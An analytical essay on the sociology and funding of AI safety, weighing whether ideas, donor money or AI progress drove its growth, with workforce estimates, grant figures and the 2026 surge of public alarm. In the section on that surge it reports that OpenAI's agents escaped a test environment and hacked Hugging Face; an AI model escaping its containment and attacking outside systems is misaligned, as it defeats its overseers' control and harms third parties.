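Burstein argues that if a movement is a desire to change society, or a sustained challenge to the authorities, then the National Association of Manufacturers belongs to one when it spends years trying to weaken workplace safety laws. Scholars usually exclude such groups by adding that movement organisations are more marginal, less established or more disruptive. But these are matters of degree, and nobody has shown where to draw the line or why. Only political parties are clearly different, because the law gives them a place on the ballot. Burstein calls all the rest "interest organizations" and wants one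 theory for them.

His own theory starts from the assumption that politicians want to be re-elected. When a large majority wants something and cares about it, politicians will follow the majority, and organisations can do little directly to change that. When the public is not paying attention, organisations have more direct influence. They can also influence politicians indirectly, by changing what people want, making them care more, or telling politicians something new about what voters think.

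News has to be surprising to have an effect. In 1991 politicians ignored demonstrations against the Gulf War in the San Francisco Bay Area, where people protest against every American war. When opponents of the war marched in Kansas City, its supporters there felt obliged to hold rallies too. By the same reasoning, a senator learns little from a crowd outside Anthropic's San Francisco office but may learn more from thirty people protesting in the rain in Kenilworth, New Jersey.

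Burstein's theory also suggests that both AI companies and AI safety groups will lose direct influence if voters come to care strongly about AI. Because most Americans already want slower development, greater public attention would still help safety groups and hurt the companies. This assumes that politicians do what majorities want, which Gilens and Page dispute.

Mario Diani tested part of Burstein's claim in *Interest organizations in social movements* (Diani, 2012) by comparing civic organisations that took part in movements with those that did not. Researchers interviewed representatives of 124 organisations in Glasgow and 134 in Bristol. In Glasgow, the movement groups were less formal and more willing to protest, but they also did more conventional lobbying. In Bristol, they chose much the same tactics as the other groups, and the groups that protested most were, if anything, more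 formal and professional than the rest.

Diani therefore largely accepts Burstein's argument about organisations. He says the choice of term mostly depends on "the academic affiliation of labeler", since sociologists say "movement" and political scientists say "interest group". But he denies that movements are just collections of organisations, because the two cities had similar organisations that worked together in different ways. For Diani, a movement consists of the ties between groups that cooperate over time and feel they belong to the same cause, so examining PauseAI alone cannot reveal one.

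Others still distinguish movement organisations from interest groups. McCarthy and Zald adopted, with some reservations, the political scientist Theodore Lowi's proposal that a movement organisation becomes an interest group once it has settled, routine ties with a government agency. The difference between routine and occasional ties can matter even if, as Burstein could object, no exact number of meetings separates them.

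Andrews and Edwards (2004) use one term, "advocacy organizations", for interest groups, movement organisations and non-profits that make public claims for or against social change, where success would harm somebody else's interests or values. PauseAI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Leading the Future would all qualify, but a programme that only trains interpretability researchers would not.

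If Burstein is right, there is no fact about whether Americans for Responsible Innovation is a lobby or part of a movement, and critics who choose the less flattering word, "lobby", have not discovered anything about it. Whether AI safety is a scientific field is still a real question, because Burstein's argument is about groups that put pressure on governments, not about how researchers judge each other's work. Diani's question about whether the groups act together also remains. A senator who hears from both PauseAI and a paid lobbyist can ask them the same questions: who pays them, how many voters agree with them, and how much those voters care.

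## Did ideas or money make AI safety grow?

Ideas came first, and they persuaded the donors whose money turned a few dozen people into a profession. Since late 2022, progress in AI has probably mattered more than ideas or money, because it has made the warnings easier to believe and some of the donors much richer. Donors built most of the policy organisations, but much of the recent growth in research probably came from people they don't fund.

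People who credit ideas say that Yudkowsky and Bostrom made a strong argument, and that rich people read it and gave money. People who credit money reply that plausible arguments about the end of the world are common, and that this one spread because a few rich people liked it and paid others to work on it. On this view, if the same donors had worried about volcanoes, volcano safety might now be a large research field. Campos and Schiff give some support to both sides. They write that the ideas circulated for years before large donors arrived, but also that it is hard to overstate the importance of Open Philanthropy's money, which let the grantmaker spread its own views about strategy.

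Progress in AI is a third possible cause. More capable models make warnings about AI more convincing and raise the value of shares held by AI safety funders such as Moskovitz. Funding and support for the ideas would then grow together even if neither had much effect on the other.

### Money and staff since 2000

Most of the early figures below come from Stephen McAleese, who collected other people's estimates in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* and *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022). He also counted staff himself in the second and in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025). The later funding figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* and from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list of eleven funders on the Effective Altruism Forum.

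| Year | Money | Full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2014 | Gifts from a few private donors | – |
| 2015 | $10 million from Musk to the Future of Life Institute | At most 30, as one participant recalls |
| 2017 | About $9 million in total | About 30 in technical research |
| 2019 | About $40 million from effective altruists | – |
| 2020 | $10 million to $50 million in total | About 50 in technical research |
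| 2022 | About $32 million from FTX's fund by August, besides other donors | About 400, including 300 technical |
| 2023 | $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund | – |
| 2024 | $168 million from Open Philanthropy | – |
| 2025 | $351 million from Coefficient Giving, about $550 million from all eleven funders | About 1,100, including 600 technical |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected from Coefficient Giving, about $1.8 billion from all eleven | – |

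Campos and Schiff put Open Philanthropy's total by 2023 at $330 million, and McAleese's figure is almost the same, though both relied on the grantmaker's own records. The jump from $46 million in 2023 to $168 million in 2024 is partly due to different definitions. McAleese counted research on risks from advanced AI, while Coefficient Giving's figures also include security and field-building. The growth since 2024 is more reliable because one organisation measured it the same way throughout. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

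The totals for all eleven funders are rougher, because some money is counted twice when funders give to each other, and the figures for 2026 are forecasts. Some of the expected increase comes from the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, but the bulletin's forecast for 2026 is $250 million. According to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026), the foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion.

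Employees of AI companies may soon give much more. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme that matches the shares they give to charity, at up to three to one. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes 2026) reports an estimate that they have pledged $23 billion, to which the company would add about $53 billion. A twentieth of that total would give AI safety $3.8 billion, more than twice what the eleven funders together expect to give in 2026. But nobody has reserved any of it for AI safety, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The company's seven founders have also promised to give away shares worth about $112 billion, but according to Anthropic's filing, they can change their minds.

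### Did the workforce really grow by 40% a year?

McAleese's counts are the source of an often-repeated claim that AI safety grew from 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. Beside it, people often quote his growth rates of 21% a year for technical staff and 30% for everyone else. These rates do not fit the claim. At 21% a year, 400 workers become about 710 after three years, and at 30% they become about 880. To reach 1,100, the workforce has to grow by about 40% a year:

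400 × 1.40³ ≈ 1,100

Technical staff doubled over the three years, or 26% a year. Non-technical staff, mostly in policy and governance, grew fivefold, or 71% a year.

McAleese fitted the lower rates to a longer period, 2010 to 2025, and they are too low for that period. To keep the model simple, he assumed that every organisation had always been its current size, so Google DeepMind appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it started. Overcounting people in the early years makes later growth look slower. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a reader remembered at most 30 people in 2015, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that his number was too high. His 2022 model, in which each organisation grew steadily from nothing, gave a growth rate of 28% a year for technical researchers.

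The 40% is uncertain too. McAleese's range for 2022 ran from 140 to 761 people, with a best estimate of 363 that he rounded up. Using 363 would raise the growth rate to 45%. But the 2025 list is longer partly because he counted more broadly. It includes ten non-technical organisations, with 107 staff, that already existed by 2021 but do not appear by name in the earlier list. Two of them, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, are closer to AI ethics than to AI safety. Without the ten, growth falls to about 35% a year. The 2022 count included about 80 people outside the organisations on its list, such as independent researchers and academics. The 2025 count leaves most such people out, so the real growth may have been faster.

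One reader accepted the uncorrected figure of 21% and concluded that AI safety was growing more slowly than research on making AI more capable, which the reader thought was growing by 30 to 40% a year. At the corrected rate of 35% or more, AI safety has roughly kept up with that research, as one would expect if progress in AI was driving both.

Donors also did not pay for all the new jobs. Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the American institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which all opened in 2023 or 2024 and employ 135 of the 1,100 workers. The number of safety papers grew even faster than the number of staff. *Whose Safety?* counted roughly twice as many at leading conferences each year as the year before from 2020 to 2025. McAleese's technical researchers could have produced that growth only by each writing far more papers,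 so many of the papers probably came from ordinary machine learning researchers outside the organisations on his list.

### Ideas with little money, 2000 to 2014

AI safety had many of its main ideas by 2014 but hardly any money. If good ideas were enough, it should have grown steadily even before donors arrived, whereas if it lacked only money, it should have stayed tiny until they arrived and then grown quickly.

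AI safety stayed tiny before the money came, but it grew slowly at first afterward. Between 2017 and 2019, annual spending rose from about $9 million to about $40 million, while the number of technical researchers grew only from about 30 in 2017 to about 50 in 2020. These estimates come from different people, and some delay is natural because new researchers take years to train. But the fastest growth came after 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write passable essays. Researchers could then experiment on something that at least resembled the systems they feared.

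The early donors heard the ideas before they funded them. Musk publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in August 2014 and gave his $10 million five months later. Holden Karnofsky's case is more informative because he first said no. In 2012 he was a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and published a long argument against giving money to Yudkowsky's institute. Moskovitz and Tuna had already set up their foundation by then, so a shortage of rich donors was not the obstacle. In 2016 Karnofsky, by then running Open Philanthropy, listed the risks of AI among the subjects on which he had changed his mind.

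The basic argument had changed little in those four years. But Bostrom had put it in a form that academics could take seriously, and some respected AI researchers had begun to share the worry. AI had also improved. In March 2016 a DeepMind program beat one of the world's best players at Go, a game that many experts had expected computers to struggle with for another decade. So it is impossible to say how much of Karnofsky's change of mind was due to better arguments and how much to better AI.

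Once donors had accepted the general idea, they influenced which version of it prospered. Campos and Schiff point out that AI safety had no university courses or recognised qualifications at the time, so funders had to back people without the usual signs of competence. Such donors tend to rely on their own opinions of the subject. From 2015 the largest grants came from people who shared Amodei's and Christiano's more hopeful outlook, and researchers who relied on experiments gained influence at the expense of Yudkowsky's circle.

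This is the best evidence that money determined which ideas prevailed, but it has limits. Open Philanthropy also funded Yudkowsky's institute. Language models turned out to be good subjects for experiments, so the experimenters would probably have gained ground whoever the donor was. There was also some money before 2015. Peter Thiel and a few others kept the institute open, and without them Bostrom might have had fewer ideas to write up.

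### The collapse of FTX

Bankman-Fried's Future Fund opened in February 2022, and by August it had given about $32 million to AI safety. Over those six months it gave money faster than Open Philanthropy did in 2023. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, the fund closed, and many groups had to return grants they had received since mid-August.

Resource mobilization theory would predict layoffs and fewer new organisations. Elite theory would predict that other rich people soon replaced Bankman-Fried. If ideas were the main cause of growth, people who already believed AI was dangerous should have carried on, although the scandal might have put newcomers off.

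McAleese counted the workforce two months before the FTX bankruptcy and again almost three years after it, and found that it had nearly tripled. The two counts could have missed a short slump in between. His 2025 list, which gives some further evidence, includes 14 technical organisations founded in 2022, 10 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. For non-technical organisations, the figures are 4, 7 and 11. So slightly fewer research groups may have started in the year after FTX fell, and more policy and advocacy groups. But a difference of four organisations could easily be chance, and a list compiled in 2025 may leave out groups that ran out of money and closed.

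This episode is almost useless as a test of whether ideas or money mattered more, because OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after the bankruptcy and its popularity brought in both new money and new believers. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, roughly four times what the Future Fund had given. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which relies mainly on Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30 million that year. A supporter of resource mobilization theory can therefore argue that AI safety survived because it found other resources.

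The Future Fund had also lasted only nine months, so few groups had come to depend on it. The episode refutes the crudest version of the money theory, that AI safety was a product of Bankman-Fried's fortune. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if Moskovitz and Tuna stopped giving, because many groups have relied on their money for years.

### The surge of September 2026

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of his posts received 24.1 million views within two days, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added their own warnings. By September 17, protesters outside Downing Street were demanding stronger safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026).

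Hinton and Daniel Kokotajlo had made similar arguments after leaving Google and OpenAI, but neither had set off anything comparable. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, thinks the difference was that people were now frightened enough to believe the warning. She quotes colleagues who point to recent news that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. They also mention worries about data centres and jobs.

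Donor money probably didn't produce the surge. If it had, donors should have paid for the message or for the people who spread it. Donors had increased their spending, and Coefficient Giving made its record commitments in August, just before Coxon resigned. But most of the large grants it describes were for research, which was very unlikely to alarm the public within a few weeks. Coxon had a salary from an AI company and didn't need a grant to post on X.

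Progress in AI explains the timing best, since the warning spread after an AI system had done something that would be a crime if a person did it. Donors and ideas still affected how people understood the incident. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, helped conduct an independent investigation of the hack, and Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. Donors had paid for people who could explain the break-in. Twenty-five years of writing about AI escaping human control had also given journalists a ready-made story for it.

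However, several causes were acting at once, and nobody seems to have asked the public the same question just before and just after the resignation. Fear was already common in October 2025, when 53% of Americans told the pollster YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

The head of AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving, the largest donor, also attributes its faster spending partly to the rapid improvement of AI, including its ability to write software, and to the growth of AI companies' revenue. Grantmakers have an obvious reason to present their decisions as responses to evidence. But the same announcement gives another reason, which fits the ideas theory less well. Coefficient Giving expects other philanthropists to bring a lot of new money and wants organisations to be large enough to use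 it, so some of the growth in 2026 is preparation for more growth.

### Why so little money reached protesters

Gates, who founded a grassroots group, calls grassroots advocacy arguably the most underfunded area in AI safety. McAleese's 2025 list, a more neutral source, supports this. Only 79 of the 1,100 workers were at organisations he classed as advocacy, and 20 of those were at PauseAI, the only one of these organisations known mainly for street protests. These figures cover only staff, so they leave out volunteers and do not show how much money each organisation received.

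Coefficient Giving's recent grants show the same preference. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. PauseAI's most ambitious funding scenario starts at €1.2 million, less than a hundredth of that amount. Coefficient Giving also took just 12 days to approve $10 million for an institute where Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

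Donors may have had good reasons to fund research rather than protest. PauseAI did not exist until 2023, so for years there were few protests to fund. Effective altruists also like to estimate what their money achieves, and a research group can at least show them its papers. But donors who agreed with Leicht or had friends at AI companies would also have favored research, and nobody can tell from a list of grants which of these motives donors had.

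There is no well-known case in AI safety of channeling in its classic form, in which a protest group takes a grant and then stops protesting. But channeling also implies that groups with their own money should feel freer to campaign publicly, and two such groups have done so. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth $665 million, and it now runs the most expensive public campaigns in AI safety. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, received $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency donor and $4 million from Vitalik Buterin that year, and it later moved from technical research to public advocacy. Two cases are limited evidence, and MIRI's leaders had another motive, because they no longer expected research to succeed in time.

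Tallinn is a partial exception among the donors. He wants speed limits and off-switches for AI, which many protesters would support, but his fund gave only about $35 million in 2025, a tenth of what Coefficient Giving gave.

The evidence therefore fits a weaker kind of channeling, in which donors influence which organisations exist. Coefficient Giving says openly that its staff consider it part of their job to help create organisations that they think should exist but don't. Activists without such support can still speak out, but they have to find their own funding.

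More money is now going into politics, though mostly not into protest. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action in 2026. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October, political committees that favour AI safety had become a major source of campaign money, while Leading the Future reported no new donations for the previous quarter. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new fund and rules out using them for lobbying or political giving. Such a rule can steer money away from campaigners even if the company did not have them in mind when writing it.

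### The answer under each label

If AI safety is a *social movement*, its protests are still so small despite widespread fear of AI because it lacks money and organisers, as resource mobilization theorists would expect. Its ideas had already reached the public, so better arguments would have added little. Political process theorists would doubt that money was the main obstacle, since residents organised against data centres with hardly any help from AI safety's donors.

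If AI safety is a *scientific field*, ideas and progress in AI should be the main reasons it grew. Frickel argues that new ideas are necessary but not sufficient without networks and alliances. That fits the first fifteen years of AI safety, which produced most of the ideas but only about 30 researchers. Another possible explanation for the small number is that there were no capable general models to study until about 2020. Money mattered as well. McAleese is fairly sure that most early academic safety groups depended on effective altruist donors, and Russell's centre at Berkeley received $11 million over five years from Open Philanthropy. After donors had paid for the first university groups, the subject began to attract researchers with other sources of income.

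If AI safety is an elite lobby, money explains its growth better than ideas do. Without Open Philanthropy, there would have been no Horizon fellows in Congress, and Georgetown's CSET would have needed another funder. Non-technical staff grew nearly three times as fast as technical staff after 2022, when funders shifted towards policy. But it was easier to fund advisers than to get officials to listen to them. Officials listened much more closely after the release of ChatGPT, which no safety donor paid for.

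These answers conflict partly because they describe different people. A think tank can depend on a donor who is irrelevant to an engineer at Google. But people also interpret the same events in opposite ways depending on which label they accept. Someone who considers AI safety a scientific field will think Coefficient Giving expanded in 2026 because good projects attracted money, while someone who considers it a lobby will see the expansion as an attempt to buy success. The announcement contains evidence for both views, since it describes more promising projects than there are people to work on them, and a programme to recruit founders for organisations that do not exist yet.

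The three accounts of AI safety differ most on what will happen if much of the Anthropic employees' money reaches it in 2027. If AI safety is a lobby, its influence should grow with its budget. If it is a field, the extra money will mostly raise salaries until more researchers have finished their training, and Coefficient Giving already encourages grantees to offer higher pay. If it is a movement, the money will make little difference unless some of it goes to organisers.

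A fall in share prices would be a better test of whether ideas or money made AI safety grow than another boom. In the first three days of trading in November 2026, the estimated value of Anthropic's charitable commitments fell from $156 billion to $144 billion, although its models were as capable as before. If AI shares fell by half and stayed there while AI kept improving, donors would have much less to give, but the warnings would be no less believable. Organisations that depend on donors would shrink whether ideas or money had driven the growth, so the test would be whether researchers and volunteers kept joining.
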